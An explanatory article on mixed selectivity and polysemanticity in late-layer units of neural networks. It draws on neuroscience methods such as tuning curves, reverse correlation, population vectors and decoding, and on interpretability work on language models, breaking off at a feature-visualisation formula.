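# Interpreting late-layer units with mixed selectivity in large neural networks

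## What are late-layer units, and what does it mean that their selectivity is mixed?

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units, or neurons, each of which turns a list of numbers into a single number. One way to start studying how a network works is to pick a unit and find out what makes it respond. Sometimes the answer is simple. In a review comparing research on brains and artificial networks, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) list single units that respond to particular objects, to curves at one orientation, to sentiment or to toxic language. But often a unit responds to several things, or to one thing only when another is absent, and no short description fits. Neuroscientists found the same behaviour in the cortex and called it mixed selectivity.

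Neuroscientists explained many sensory neurons by controlling the stimulus and watching the response, and many motor neurons by correlating activity with movement. A unit deep inside a large network may be far from both the input and the output, so we don't know how much we can learn about it with either method.

### From the input to the output

Most units multiply each incoming number by a weight, add up the results and pass the sum through a fixed nonlinear function to produce the unit's activation. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Units that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer. A unit's selectivity, or tuning, is how its activation varies with some property of the input, the context or the output. In an image classifier, the first layer takes in pixel values, later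 layers take in the activations of earlier ones, and the last layer gives a score for each category.

Language models mostly use a design called the transformer. The model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as two additions:

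h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention part moves information between token positions. The MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron) then works on each position separately:

MLP(h′) = W₂ σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂

Here σ is the nonlinear function, and the units are the elements of σ(W₁h′ + b₁). There are usually far more units than numbers in the stream. Each unit has a row of W₁, the weights it applies to the stream, and a column of W₂, a fixed direction that the block adds to the stream in proportion to the unit's activation. So one can describe a unit by the inputs that activate it (an input-side description) or by the effect of its activation on the network's output (an output-side description). After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into logits, the scores of all possible next tokens before the model converts them into probabilities.

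Units work differently in some newer models. Barez and colleagues mention gated blocks, as in Llama 3, where a unit's value is the product of two weighted sums, one of which has first passed through a nonlinear function. They also mention mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, which send each token through only some of their MLP units, so many units have no activation to explain for that token.

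Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. A unit in the last MLP block can affect only the logits. A unit two thirds of the way up also affects the logits, since its contribution stays in the stream unless something cancels it, but every later layer takes that contribution as input and may use it in further computation. People call both units "late", but findings about the last layers need not hold for the deeper middle layers, or vice versa.

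### Sensory, motor and association units

He et al. describe the usual division of the cortex into perceptual, motor and association areas. If a network were divided the same way, its early layers would correspond to sensory neurons, its last layers to motor neurons, and the layers between to association cortex, where cells combine signals from many sources.

The comparison between early layers and sensory neurons has the best support, at least for vision. Barez and colleagues report that Zeiler and Fergus inspected the image classifier AlexNet in 2014 and found edges in the early layers and increasingly complex patterns in the deeper ones. The comparison between late layers and motor neurons rests mostly on position, since a last-layer unit acts almost directly on the logits, much as a motor neuron does on its muscle.

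The gradient from simple to complex partly breaks down in language models. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) tested how few neurons a simple classifier needs to detect a given feature of the text. Early layers represented many features through combinations of neurons, while middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to single features. The brain also departs from the gradient. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (Johnston, Palmer and Freedman, 2020) reports that researchers have observed nonlinear mixing throughout primary sensory and motor areas as well as decision-making ones.

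Networks are also easier to study than brains because researchers have much more access to them. A neuroscientist can observe and intervene only within tight technical and ethical limits, and the same stimulus can produce different spikes when it is repeated. Someone who has a network's files can read every weight and activation, replay an input as often as they like, change one word and run it again, or overwrite one unit's value in the middle of the computation. He et al. note an exception for models that outsiders can reach only through an API. Units are also much simpler than cells, which have a chemistry that no weighted sum captures. If a late unit in an open model remains unexplained, that can't easily be blamed on missing data about the network.

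### Pure, linear and nonlinear mixing

Take two properties, A and B, each of which is either absent (0) or present (1), and write a unit's response as

r = b₀ + b₁·A + b₂·B + b₃·A·B

In the formula, b₀ is the response when neither property is present, b₁ is what A adds when B is absent, b₂ is what B adds when A is absent, and b₃ is the correction when both are present. The formula has four coefficients and there are four combinations of A and B, so it fits any set of four responses exactly. It is only a way to sort the possibilities and does not describe a mechanism.

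A unit has pure selectivity if it depends on one property alone, for example when b₁ is nonzero and b₂ and b₃ are both zero. It has linear mixed selectivity if A and B both matter and their effects add, so that b₃ is zero. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, illustrate this with a neuron whose firing follows a weighted sum of sound loudness and visual contrast. If b₃ is nonzero, the selectivity is mixed and nonlinear. Taylor and Xu (2024), in *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category*, describe this as a statistical interaction effect, which an analysis of variance tests for.

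The meaning of "mixed selectivity" varies. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, applied the term to cells in the prefrontal cortex whose tuning mixes several aspects of a task. The review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* reserves it for nonlinear mixing, because recordings have shown linear mixing only marginally. The wider sense, which includes both kinds, is safer for artificial networks because their units compute weighted sums, which can easily mix two signals linearly.

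Suppose a unit in a language model responds as r = 6A + 4B − 10AB, where A is 1 if a sentence contains a negation, B is 1 if its adjective is unfavourable, and each is otherwise 0. "The film was good" gives 0, "not good" gives 6, "terrible" gives 4 and "not terrible" gives 0.

Negation raises the unit's response by 6 when the adjective is favourable and lowers it by 4 when the adjective is unfavourable. Averaging over the adjectives makes negation look like a minor influence, because the mean response rises only from 2 without negation to 3 with it. If the four kinds of sentence are equally common, the best model that gives the adjective and negation separate, additive effects accounts for only about 7 percent of the variance in the response. The interaction between them accounts for the rest.

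| Response | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Average change when A appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6A (pure) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | +6 |
| 6A + 4B (linear mixed) | 0 | 6 | 4 | 10 | +6 |
| 6AB (nonlinear, a conjunction) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | +3 |
| 6A + 4B − 10AB (nonlinear) | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 | +1 |
| 6A + 6B − 12AB (nonlinear) | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The averages also depend on which sentences the investigator uses, even though the unit and its weights stay the same. Suppose a share p of the sentences has an unfavourable adjective, and this share is the same with and without negation. The average effect of negation on the invented unit is then 6 − 10p. In a collection of mostly kind reviews, with p at 0.1, the effect is +5 and the unit looks like a negation detector. In a collection of mostly harsh ones, with p at 0.9, the effect is −3 and negation seems to suppress the unit. When p is 0.6,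 the average effect is zero.

The unit in the bottom row of the table, the extreme case, gives 6 when A and B differ and 0 when they agree, a pattern called exclusive-or (XOR). If all four combinations are equally common, its average response is 3 with or without a negation, and 3 whether or not the adjective is unfavourable, so both tuning curves are flat. A survey that tested one property at a time would classify the unit as unresponsive, even though A and B together completely determine its response. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports such cells in brains too, where they encode the XOR of two cues in a navigation task in which that combination determined the direction of the reward.

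Which of these patterns a unit can show depends partly on its depth. A conjunction needs only a threshold. For example, a ReLU unit that adds A and B and subtracts 1 stays at zero until both are present. XOR needs more. Suppose each property adds a fixed amount to the unit's weighted sum, the sum is zero or below when both are absent, and either property alone lifts it above zero. Both together then lift it higher, so the unit can't output zero. To do so, it needs a negatively weighted input that already represents the combination, which an earlier part of the network must compute. (A gated unit can compute XOR in one step because it multiplies.) This is one reason to expect patterns like XOR away from the input, though it doesn't show how common they are.

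### Mixed selectivity and polysemanticity

Interpretability researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows a unit in one of the last layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to dog noses and metal poles, and maybe to boats. It also shows a unit in the language model GPT2-Medium that responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small", "lame" and "tired", and to some prepositions.

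People usually find units with mixed selectivity by collecting the inputs that activate a unit most and noticing that they fall into separate groups. The stricter, formal definition from Barez and colleagues requires that the activation be large for two distinct concepts and that intervening on it change the model's behaviour with respect to both. By that standard, a mismatched set of top examples suggests that a unit has mixed selectivity but doesn't establish it.

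Many authors treat the neuroscientists' term "mixed selectivity" and "polysemanticity" as synonyms, as Black and colleagues do in a footnote. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, define mixed selectivity as representing "multiple unrelated features", and He and colleagues call the two notions similar. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, use a third term, "superposition", for responses to combinations of features. Strictly, superposition means packing more features into a layer than it has dimensions, which is one possible cause of mixed responses. Saha and colleagues use the word more strictly later in the paper.

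A polysemantic unit depends on more than one thing, but a unit with mixed selectivity isn't necessarily polysemantic. The XOR unit in the film review example is as nonlinearly mixed as a unit can be, yet it has one sensible meaning, which is that the verdict is unfavourable. If we define a property C as "the verdict is unfavourable", the same unit has pure selectivity for C. Taylor and Xu discuss a similar case, the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that responds to one combination of features (female, actress and blonde-haired, in their example) but to none of them singly. They count it as a special case of nonlinear mixed selectivity, though nobody would call it polysemantic.

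A polysemantic unit can be linear. If dog noses add 5 to a unit's response, metal poles add 5, and an image with both adds 10, then the responses to the parts predict the response to the whole, even though the unit responds to two unrelated things. In the GPT2-Medium example, a token cannot be both a comma and an adjective, so the product A·B is always zero and no data could determine the interaction coefficient b₃.

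Conflating the terms therefore hides a practical difference. For the film-review unit, a list of separate triggers would be misleading, and the investigator has to vary negation and adjective jointly or find C. For the nose-and-pole unit, a list may correctly describe its inputs, but the difficulty is then downstream, where any item on the list could have caused a strong activation. Fusi and colleagues write that the activity of a single mixed-selectivity neuron means nothing by itself, and that only other neurons can resolve what it encodes. That is fair for a unit with several unrelated triggers, but too strong for one that fires for a single conjunction, because one strong response is then enough to indicate that the conjunction is present.

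Calling the things a unit responds to "unrelated" is a judgement by the person looking. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may use concepts for which people have no natural description. Perhaps dog noses and metal poles share some glint or contour that the classifier uses, and the unit has a single meaning. An image with the suspected contour but no nose or pole might settle this, while more pictures of noses and poles would not.

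## How were sensory and motor neurons explained, and where did the methods fail?

### Controlling the stimulus

In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded single cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area that visual signals reach, of anaesthetised cats. Spots of light, which drive retinal cells well, got little response. By Hubel's later account, they found a better stimulus by accident when the edge of a glass slide cast a faint moving line as they pushed it into the projector, and the cell fired vigorously. It responded to the line at one orientation and hardly at all at others. Their paper *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (1959) made orientation the standard example of what a cortical cell can respond to.

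Later experimenters turned the discovery into a routine. They choose one variable s, such as the angle of a bar, and hold everything else about the stimulus fixed (its position, length, contrast and speed). They present each value of s several times in random order, count the spikes in a fixed window after each presentation, and average the counts:

f(s) = (1/n) Σ rᵢ(s)

Here rᵢ(s) is the count on the i-th of n presentations. Averaging matters because a neuron's count varies across presentations of the same stimulus. The plot of f against s is the cell's tuning curve. For many V1 cells the curve has a single peak, and the angle at that peak is the cell's preferred orientation.

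A tuning curve describes the cell only along the variable the experimenter chose, and each added variable multiplies the number of combinations to test. Five variables with ten values each give 100,000 combinations. With twenty repeats of each combination, at one presentation per second, the experiment would take 23 days without a break.

Reverse correlation avoids choosing a variable. The experimenter shows a rapid stream of random images, for example grids of flickering pixels, and works backwards from the spikes. The spike-triggered average is the mean of the images that came a short time τ before each of the N spikes:

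STA = (1/N) Σ s(tᵢ − τ)

Pixels that don't affect the cell were bright as often as dark before a spike, so they average out to grey. The pixels that do affect it remain as a map of light and dark regions. Jones and Palmer (1987), in *An evaluation of the two-dimensional Gabor filter model of simple receptive fields in cat striate cortex*, obtained such maps from V1 cells and fitted them with Gabor functions:

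g(x, y) = exp(−x²/2σ₁² − y²/2σ₂²) · cos(2πkx + φ)

This is a patch of stripes that fades towards its edges. k sets how fine the stripes are, φ sets where they start, and σ₁ and σ₂ set the size of the patch. A handful of numbers therefore replaces a map of hundreds of pixels, which is about as good as the explanation of a single neuron gets.

Reverse correlation assumes a linear-nonlinear model, r = f(w·s), in which the cell takes a sum of the pixel values s, weighted by w, and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function f. If the random pixels are independent and Gaussian, the spike-triggered average recovers w up to scale, as long as f doesn't treat positive and negative sums alike. This works because each image can be split into a part along w and a remainder. The remainder doesn't affect the response and is independent of the part along w, so it averages to zero. The experimenter can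 then find f by grouping the images into bins by w·s and plotting the mean response in each bin.

A ReLU unit in the first layer of an image classifier is exactly a linear-nonlinear model. Someone without access to its weights could recover them this way. A deeper unit applies the same formula to the outputs of other units, so its response to the pixels generally does not have the form f(w·s).

Even in V1, the spike-triggered average fails for some cells. Suppose an image has two pixels, each randomly bright or dark. If a cell fires only when the left pixel is bright and the right one dark, its spike-triggered average shows exactly that pattern. If a cell fires whenever the pixels differ, its average is uniform grey, because half its spikes follow a bright-dark pair and half a dark-bright pair. This is the exclusive-or unit again, whose response to each variable alone is flat. Hubel and Wiesel's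 "complex cells" behave similarly. They respond to an edge of the right orientation almost anywhere in their receptive field (the part of the visual field that affects them), whichever side is bright, so the average image before their spikes is close to blank.

Spike-triggered covariance addresses this problem by measuring how pixel values vary together before a spike, instead of averaging the images. For the cell that fires when the two pixels differ, the two values are always opposite before a spike, and the covariance shows this. The method captures interactions between pairs of pixels, but it needs more data than the average does and can still miss a dependence on three or more pixels jointly.

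### Correlating activity with movement

To study a neuron in motor cortex, an experimenter can train an animal to make particular movements and look for a relation between the movements and the neuron's firing. The experimenter can't set the neuron's input as they can for a sensory neuron, because most of that input comes from elsewhere in the brain.

Georgopoulos, Kalaska and colleagues did this in *On the relations between the direction of two-dimensional arm movements and cell discharge in primate motor cortex* (1982). Their monkeys moved a handle from a central point to one of eight targets arranged in a circle. Of 606 cells related to movements of the upper arm, 323 were active in the task, and the firing of 241 of those varied in an orderly way with the direction of the reach. For about three quarters of the 241, a cosine gave a good fit:

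D(θ) = b + c · cos(θ − θ₀)

D is the firing rate, θ is the direction of the reach, θ₀ is the direction for which the cell fires most, b is the mean rate and c is the depth of the tuning. The result is deservedly famous, but the cosine fitted only about 30 percent of the 606 cells.

Cosine tuning is broad, so one cell gives a poor estimate of where the arm will go. Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986), in *Neuronal population coding of movement direction*, combined the cells into a population vector:

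P(θ) = Σ (Dᵢ(θ) − bᵢ) · Cᵢ

Cᵢ is a unit vector in the i-th cell's preferred direction. Each cell contributes its vector weighted by its firing rate minus its mean rate, so a cell firing below its mean contributes a vector in the opposite direction.

For example, if four cells have preferred directions of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, each with c = 10, their weights for a reach at 30 degrees are 8.7, 5, −8.7 and −5. The first and third cells together contribute 17.3 along 0 degrees, the second and fourth contribute 10 along 90 degrees, and the sum points at 30 degrees. With N cells whose preferred directions are spread evenly around the circle, the sum always has length Nc/2 and points along the reach. If the preferred directions cluster, the sum is biased.

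Some motor cells can be tested more directly, by measuring their effect on muscles rather than correlating their firing with movement. Fetz and Cheney (1980), in *Postspike facilitation of forelimb muscle activity by primate corticomotoneuronal cells*, averaged a muscle's electrical activity just after each spike of a cortical cell. For some cells, the average showed a small bump a few milliseconds after the spike, which is good evidence of a nearly direct connection.

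### What the methods take for granted

Both methods work only if the cell's activity depends on few variables, because otherwise there are too many combinations to test. The investigator also has to know in advance what those variables are, or discover them by chance. Reverse correlation relaxes this second requirement, but only for cells that are close to a simple filter of the raw image. Finally, the investigator has to be able to change one variable while holding the others fixed. This is easy when rotating a bar without changing its contrast, but much harder when changing the direction of a reach without changing the muscle forces, because the mechanics of the arm link the two.

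These methods work better on neurons with a short path to the eye or the muscle. A V1 cell is only a few connections from the retina, so its response follows the image fairly closely. A late unit in a language model may meet none of the conditions these methods need. Nobody knows beforehand which properties of the text it depends on, and most properties of a text can't be changed without changing others.

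Averaging over repeated trials also assumes that a cell's tuning stays the same. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) report that tuning can change during a response. They recorded face-responsive cells in the macaque inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway. The cells' tuning was at first suited to detecting faces, but the cells then shifted rapidly and together to a tuning suited to telling individual faces apart. A single tuning curve averaged over the whole response would blend the two.

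### The dispute over V1

Olshausen and Field (2005) argued in *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* that neuroscientists understood only 10 to 20 percent of how V1 operates under normal conditions, even though V1 should be where the sensory method is safest. They reached this figure by multiplying the share of V1 cells that experimenters had properly sampled by the share of the variation in those cells' responses that the models could predict. Both shares were rough guesses near 40 percent.

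They objected to how cells were sampled. Electrodes pick up large, active cells, and experimenters look for cells that respond to their chosen stimuli, so a cell that stays silent for bars and gratings never enters the data. They also objected to the stimuli. Responses to natural scenes depend on context outside the receptive field and on interactions that a bar on a blank screen never evokes, so a model that fits responses to gratings well can still fit responses to natural scenes badly.

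Rust and Movshon (2005) defended simple stimuli in *In praise of artifice*. The features of a natural image are correlated, so it is hard to attribute a response to any one of them, whereas an artificial stimulus can isolate the variable a hypothesis is about. This seems right for testing hypotheses, but an experiment with gratings doesn't show how much of the cell's ordinary activity the hypothesis explains, which was Olshausen and Field's question.

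A second reply is that the percentage has risen. In *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019) used artificial networks to predict V1 responses and accounted for about half of the variance that was not due to noise, several times what a linear-nonlinear model achieved on the same cells. But a convolutional network with many layers is too complex for anyone to understand as a whole, so the better predictions lacked the simplicity that made Gabor functions attractive.

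In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) try to recover a verbal description of what each neuron responds to. They studied 438 neurons in macaque V1 and 205 in V4, a middle stage of the visual pathway for which no general formula like the Gabor function exists. They ran 1.2 million photographs through a "digital twin", a deep network trained to predict each neuron's responses, and selected the 15 images with the highest predicted responses and the 15 with the lowest for each neuron. A language model turned captions of those images into a short description of what drives the neuron and what suppresses it, and an image generator then made new pictures from the description.

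For 96.1 percent of the V4 neurons, the new pictures produced predicted responses above the 95th percentile of responses to natural images. Random photographs did so for about 10 percent. The activating descriptions worked about equally well in V1, but the suppressing ones succeeded for only 56 percent of V1 neurons, compared with 97.6 percent in V4.

Lad and colleagues argue that older experiments, with hundreds or thousands of stimuli, may have made neurons look less interpretable than they are because the best stimulus was never in the set. This is a serious objection to any claim that a neuron has no simple description. However, their test is fairly lenient. All the responses come from the model, not the monkeys. A neuron with two unrelated triggers could also pass with a description that mentions only one, since pictures made from that description would still excite the neuron strongly.

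### Do motor neurons encode movement?

The dispute over motor cortex went deeper, because it concerned whether the cosine meant anything. Mussa-Ivaldi (1988), in *Do neurons in the motor cortex encode movement direction?*, showed that a cell concerned with muscles would produce it too. Suppose a cell's firing rises in proportion to the speed at which some muscle shortens. For small movements from one posture, that speed is a weighted sum of the two components of the hand's velocity. If the hand moves at speed v in direction θ, then

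D = b + a₁v·cos θ + a₂v·sin θ = b + v·√(a₁² + a₂²)·cos(θ − θ₀)

This is the same cosine. Any quantity that depends linearly on velocity in the plane will show cosine tuning to direction, so a good fit can't show which quantity the cell's activity relates to. The population vector can't show this either, because it would point along the reach in each case.

Experimenters can try to design a task that breaks the correlation. Kakei, Hoffman and Strick (1999), in *Muscle and movement representations in the primary motor cortex*, had monkeys move the wrist in the same directions with the forearm rotated into different postures. Rotation changes which muscles produce a given movement in space. Of 88 neurons, 28 changed their activity with posture much as muscles do, while 44 kept their relation to the direction in space. So the correlational method can do better than Mussa-Ivaldi's argument suggests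 if the experimenter thinks of the right control. But the experiment compared only three candidate variables (muscle activity, the direction of movement at the wrist joint and the direction in space), and a fourth that nobody proposed could explain the activity of either group.

Fetz (1992) doubted that researchers should look for such variables at all. *Are movement parameters recognizably coded in the activity of single neurons?* points out that an experimenter with enough cells and enough parameters will always find some cells that match some parameter, and will tend to report those. Fetz also cited small simulated networks trained to turn an input signal into a motor output. The networks performed the task and researchers could inspect every connection, but the internal units developed activity patterns that matched no parameter of the movement.

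Churchland and Shenoy (2007) supported this view with recordings in *Temporal complexity and heterogeneity of single-neuron activity in premotor and motor cortex*. They trained monkeys to reach at two instructed speeds, consistently enough that many trials could be averaged without blurring the timing. Tuning to direction was prominent, but a neuron's preferred direction often changed during a single reach, or with the speed or distance of the reach. Many responses rose and fell several times, and it was not unusual for a neuron to show a pattern that no other recorded neuron shared. The responses rarely if ever resembled muscle activity, and they varied in many more independent ways than a moderate number of movement parameters could explain.

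Churchland and Shenoy left two readings open. The cells may each represent a mixture of many parameters, or they may not represent parameters at all. On the second reading, their activity is just what a recurrent network (one whose units feed back on one another) needs to produce the right output over time, so the question "what does this cell encode?" has no good answer, even for a cell fairly close to the muscles.

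The strongest practical evidence for the older approach comes from prosthetics. In *Cortical control of a prosthetic arm for self-feeding* (2008), Velliste, Perel and colleagues used a version of the population vector to let monkeys steer a robotic arm to pieces of food and bring them to their mouths. This shows that the vector carries usable information about intended movement. But a decoder needs only a reliable correlation, and the monkeys could watch the arm and adjust their activity to correct its path. The decoder's success is therefore compatible with either of Churchland and Shenoy's readings.

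### Decoding what no single cell carries

Mixed responses are too common in association cortex to set aside. Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings of 237 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys doing a memory task. The monkey saw one of four objects, then after a delay one of the remaining three, and had to remember both objects and their order through a second delay. In recognition blocks, it then saw a test sequence and had to release a bar if the sequence matched. In recall blocks, it saw three objects together and had to look at the two remembered ones in the right order. The four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two task types gave 24 conditions.

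Most neurons were selective for at least one of the three variables at some point in the trial, and a large proportion combined variables nonlinearly. One neuron fired for object C as the first object, and more strongly in recognition blocks. Another fired mostly for A and D as second objects, but only in recall blocks and only if C had come first, so describing it in terms of one variable would not be much use.

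A neuron is usually called selective for task type if its average response differs between recognition and recall. In the central experiment, Rigotti and colleagues removed this selectivity from every neuron in the data. They added noise to each neuron's responses to make the two averages equal, while keeping the differences between individual conditions. They then trained a decoder on the whole population to identify which task the monkey was doing, and tested it on trials not used in training.

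Before the manipulation, accuracy peaked near 100 percent. Afterwards, it was at chance early in the trial and rose steadily as the monkey saw more objects, approaching the accuracy of the intact data. Accuracy also rose with the number of neurons. The same approach worked for the identities of the first two objects.

Two invented neurons show how this is possible. Suppose the task and the object can each be 0 or 1. Neuron X fires at 6 when the task and object differ, and neuron Y fires at 6 when the object is 1.

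| Task | Object | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Each neuron averages 3 in both tasks, so neither is selective for the task. But X and Y agree whenever the task is 0 and disagree whenever it is 1, so the pair determines the task.

A decoder that applies a threshold to a single weighted sum of the neurons can't get every condition right. Each neuron has the same average activity in both tasks, so any weighted sum also has the same average in both. The sums for one task therefore can't all lie above the threshold while the sums for the other all lie below it. In the example, such a decoder gets at most three of the four situations right, and with 24 conditions it gets at most 23. Before any object appears on the screen, there are only two conditions, and they look identical to the decoder. This fits the measured accuracy, which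 started at chance and rose as objects appeared.

Rigotti and colleagues also measured how many distinctions the population could support. There are 2²⁴, or about 17 million, ways to sort 24 conditions into two groups. They estimated how many of these sortings a thresholded weighted sum of the recorded activity could produce, and took the base-2 logarithm of that number as the dimensionality of the representation. The dimensionality reached the maximum of 24 as they enlarged the population. For simulated neurons with similar noise that each encoded a single variable, it stayed below 8. A population of cells that each fire in only one condition could also reach 24, but the recorded neurons responded in too many conditions for that to be the explanation.

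When monkeys made mistakes in the recall task, the dimensionality of the neural activity fell, although a decoder could still read both objects from it as well as on correct trials. The fall disappeared when the investigators subtracted the nonlinear part of each neuron's selectivity, but not when they subtracted the linear part. Correct behaviour was therefore associated with the nonlinear part, which tuning curves describe worst, and this is one sign that mixed selectivity may help computation.

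These results have limits. The population was partly assembled from neurons recorded in different sessions. To go beyond 237 cells, the investigators created extra ones by swapping the object labels of recorded cells. The link between mixing and errors is a correlation, since nobody disrupted the mixing to see whether errors followed.

### Looking for categories across the mouse cortex

Two example neurons and 237 cells from one area can't show how common mixed responses are across the cortex. Posani, Wang and colleagues examined 43 regions of the mouse cortex in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, a November 2024 preprint that Nature published in 2026 under a different title. The recordings come from the International Brain Laboratory, a group of labs that trained mice on the same task. A mouse sees a pattern on the left or right of a screen and turns a wheel to bring it to the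 centre for a drop of water. In some blocks of trials the pattern appears on the left 80 percent of the time, and in others it appears on the right 80 percent of the time.

The researchers fitted a regression to each of 13,733 neurons, using eight variables: the block, the side and contrast of the pattern, the mouse's choice, the outcome, wheel speed, whisker movement and licking. They summed the effect of each variable over the trial, which gave every neuron a profile of eight numbers. Each neuron can then be plotted as a point in eight-dimensional space. If a region contains functional types of neuron, its points should form separate clusters.

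A clustering algorithm will always return clusters, even when the data have none. Posani and colleagues therefore scored how compact and well separated the clusters were, and compared the result with scores from artificial data drawn from a single Gaussian distribution with the same number of neurons and the same means and correlations. Some clusters that looked convincing in the visual cortex also appeared in the artificial data.

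Among regions with enough responsive neurons to test, only three had higher clustering scores than the artificial clouds after correction for multiple tests. These were all primary sensory areas, namely the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex and part of the primary somatosensory cortex. Regions further from the senses in the anatomical hierarchy also tended to have lower clustering scores (rank correlation −0.63). The trend was nearly the same (−0.62) when the investigators replaced the regression with average firing rates in 16 combinations of conditions.

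The test measured whether neurons fall into types, and a type can itself have mixed selectivity, so the result doesn't quite show that selectivity is pure in sensory areas and mixed elsewhere. In primary visual cortex, the variables that mattered most for the clusters were block, whisker movement, contrast and choice, which are not all visual. A region would count as categorical even if it held just two types of neuron, each with a complicated response shared by all its members. Areas along the hierarchy differ in whether an explanation of one neuron can serve for many others. In most of the cortex it can't, which may be a bigger problem than mixed selectivity for anyone who hopes to explain a brain or a network one unit at a time.

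*Rarely categorical, highly separable neural representations along the cortical hierarchy* (Posani, 2026), a talk abstract, reports that selectivity is rarely categorical within one region, but is categorical across the whole cortex and follows the anatomical connections between regions. A neuron's selectivity profile therefore gives some idea of where in the cortex it sits.

Stefano Fusi, one of the senior authors, says in *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, that specialised neurons exist but are exceptions. In The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, his colleague Liam Paninski explains why earlier work may have found so many specialised neurons. Experimenters lowered a single electrode into the brain, which can miss quieter cells nearby that respond to a range of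 things. Olshausen and Field had raised a similar objection to studies of V1. Fusi also told The Transmitter that neurons might behave differently in more emotional, realistic situations.

The regression results also call for caution. On average, the regression explained only 16 percent of the variance in a neuron's activity, though this was better than simple averages per condition. Some of the remaining variance is noise, but some may reflect unmeasured variables. A neuron could appear to mix the eight measured variables because it tracks a ninth that correlates with several of them. Failing to beat the artificial clouds is also weaker evidence than beating them, especially for regions with few neurons.

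### The methods on a known machine

In all these disputes, nobody knows the right answer about the cortex. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods on something people do understand, a 1970s chip called the MOS 6502. Their simulation of the chip had about 3,500 transistors and ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record every transistor without noise. They also knew what a satisfactory explanation would contain, because engineers had designed the chip out of logic gates, registers and an arithmetic unit.

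For the tuning test, they treated each transistor's switching as spikes and plotted it against the brightness of the pixel the chip had most recently sent to the screen. Some transistors had clean tuning curves like those in papers on visual cortex. None of them has the function of representing brightness. Their switching correlates with it because both depend on the running program.

For the lesion test, they disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Many lesions had no effect, and many others stopped all three games. A smaller group stopped just one game. The transistor disabled in such a case performs some elementary operation that one game happens to need at that point and the others don't, so it would be careless to call it a "Donkey Kong transistor". Other standard analyses, including some that looked at many transistors together, also revealed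 structure in the data but not the chip's actual organisation.

The obvious objection is that chips and brains are built differently. A chip runs in step with a clock, consists of many copies of a few kinds of component, and has little redundancy, whereas a cortex can usually lose a neuron without losing any function. A transistor may also be the wrong counterpart for a neuron, which combines thousands of inputs and does more than a switch. A logic gate or a whole register might be a fairer comparison, and the methods might work better at that level.

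The experiments were also crude compared with those of a good laboratory. They tested a tiny range of behaviour, just three games, and used a blunt measure of it, whether a game started. A neuroscientist would have wanted to feed the chip simple, controlled inputs and vary them one at a time. The circuit for addition might have been much easier to find if the chip had run a program that only added pairs of numbers.

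These objections weaken any inference from the chip to neuroscience as a whole, but they apply less to the tuning curves. The curves were accurate, but the label "tuned to brightness" was still wrong about the transistor's function, and the error did not come from noise, missing data or redundancy. An artificial network can be inspected as fully as the chip, but its weights came from training, so there is no designer's diagram against which to check a unit's label.

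## How well do controlled inputs explain late-layer units?

A network suits the stimulus method better than an animal does because researchers can replay any input and read every activation. But like Hubel and Wiesel, they do not know in advance which properties of the input affect a deep unit. Most input-side methods therefore first search for inputs that activate the unit strongly, then try to describe them.

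### Finding what drives a unit

The simplest search is to run a large collection of inputs through the network and sort them by the unit's activation. A person then looks for a common theme in the top examples. A unit in a language model has an activation at every token, so researchers usually rank passages by the unit's highest activation in each and highlight the tokens where it was most active.

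Units in gated models can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, so each unit needs two lists, one for each sign. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows a unit in the language model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whose positive list includes mentions of the eastern Sierra and the East Coast, while its negative list includes mentions of Portland and Puget Sound.

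Like reverse correlation, this search needs no hypothesis about the unit. But the properties of real texts and photographs are correlated, unlike the independently flickering pixels in reverse correlation. If every top example is a question about a song, the unit may respond to songs, to questions or to the quotation marks around a title.

Feature visualisation creates an input instead of searching for one. It starts from a noisy image x and repeatedly changes every pixel a little in whichever direction raises the unit's activation a:

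x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

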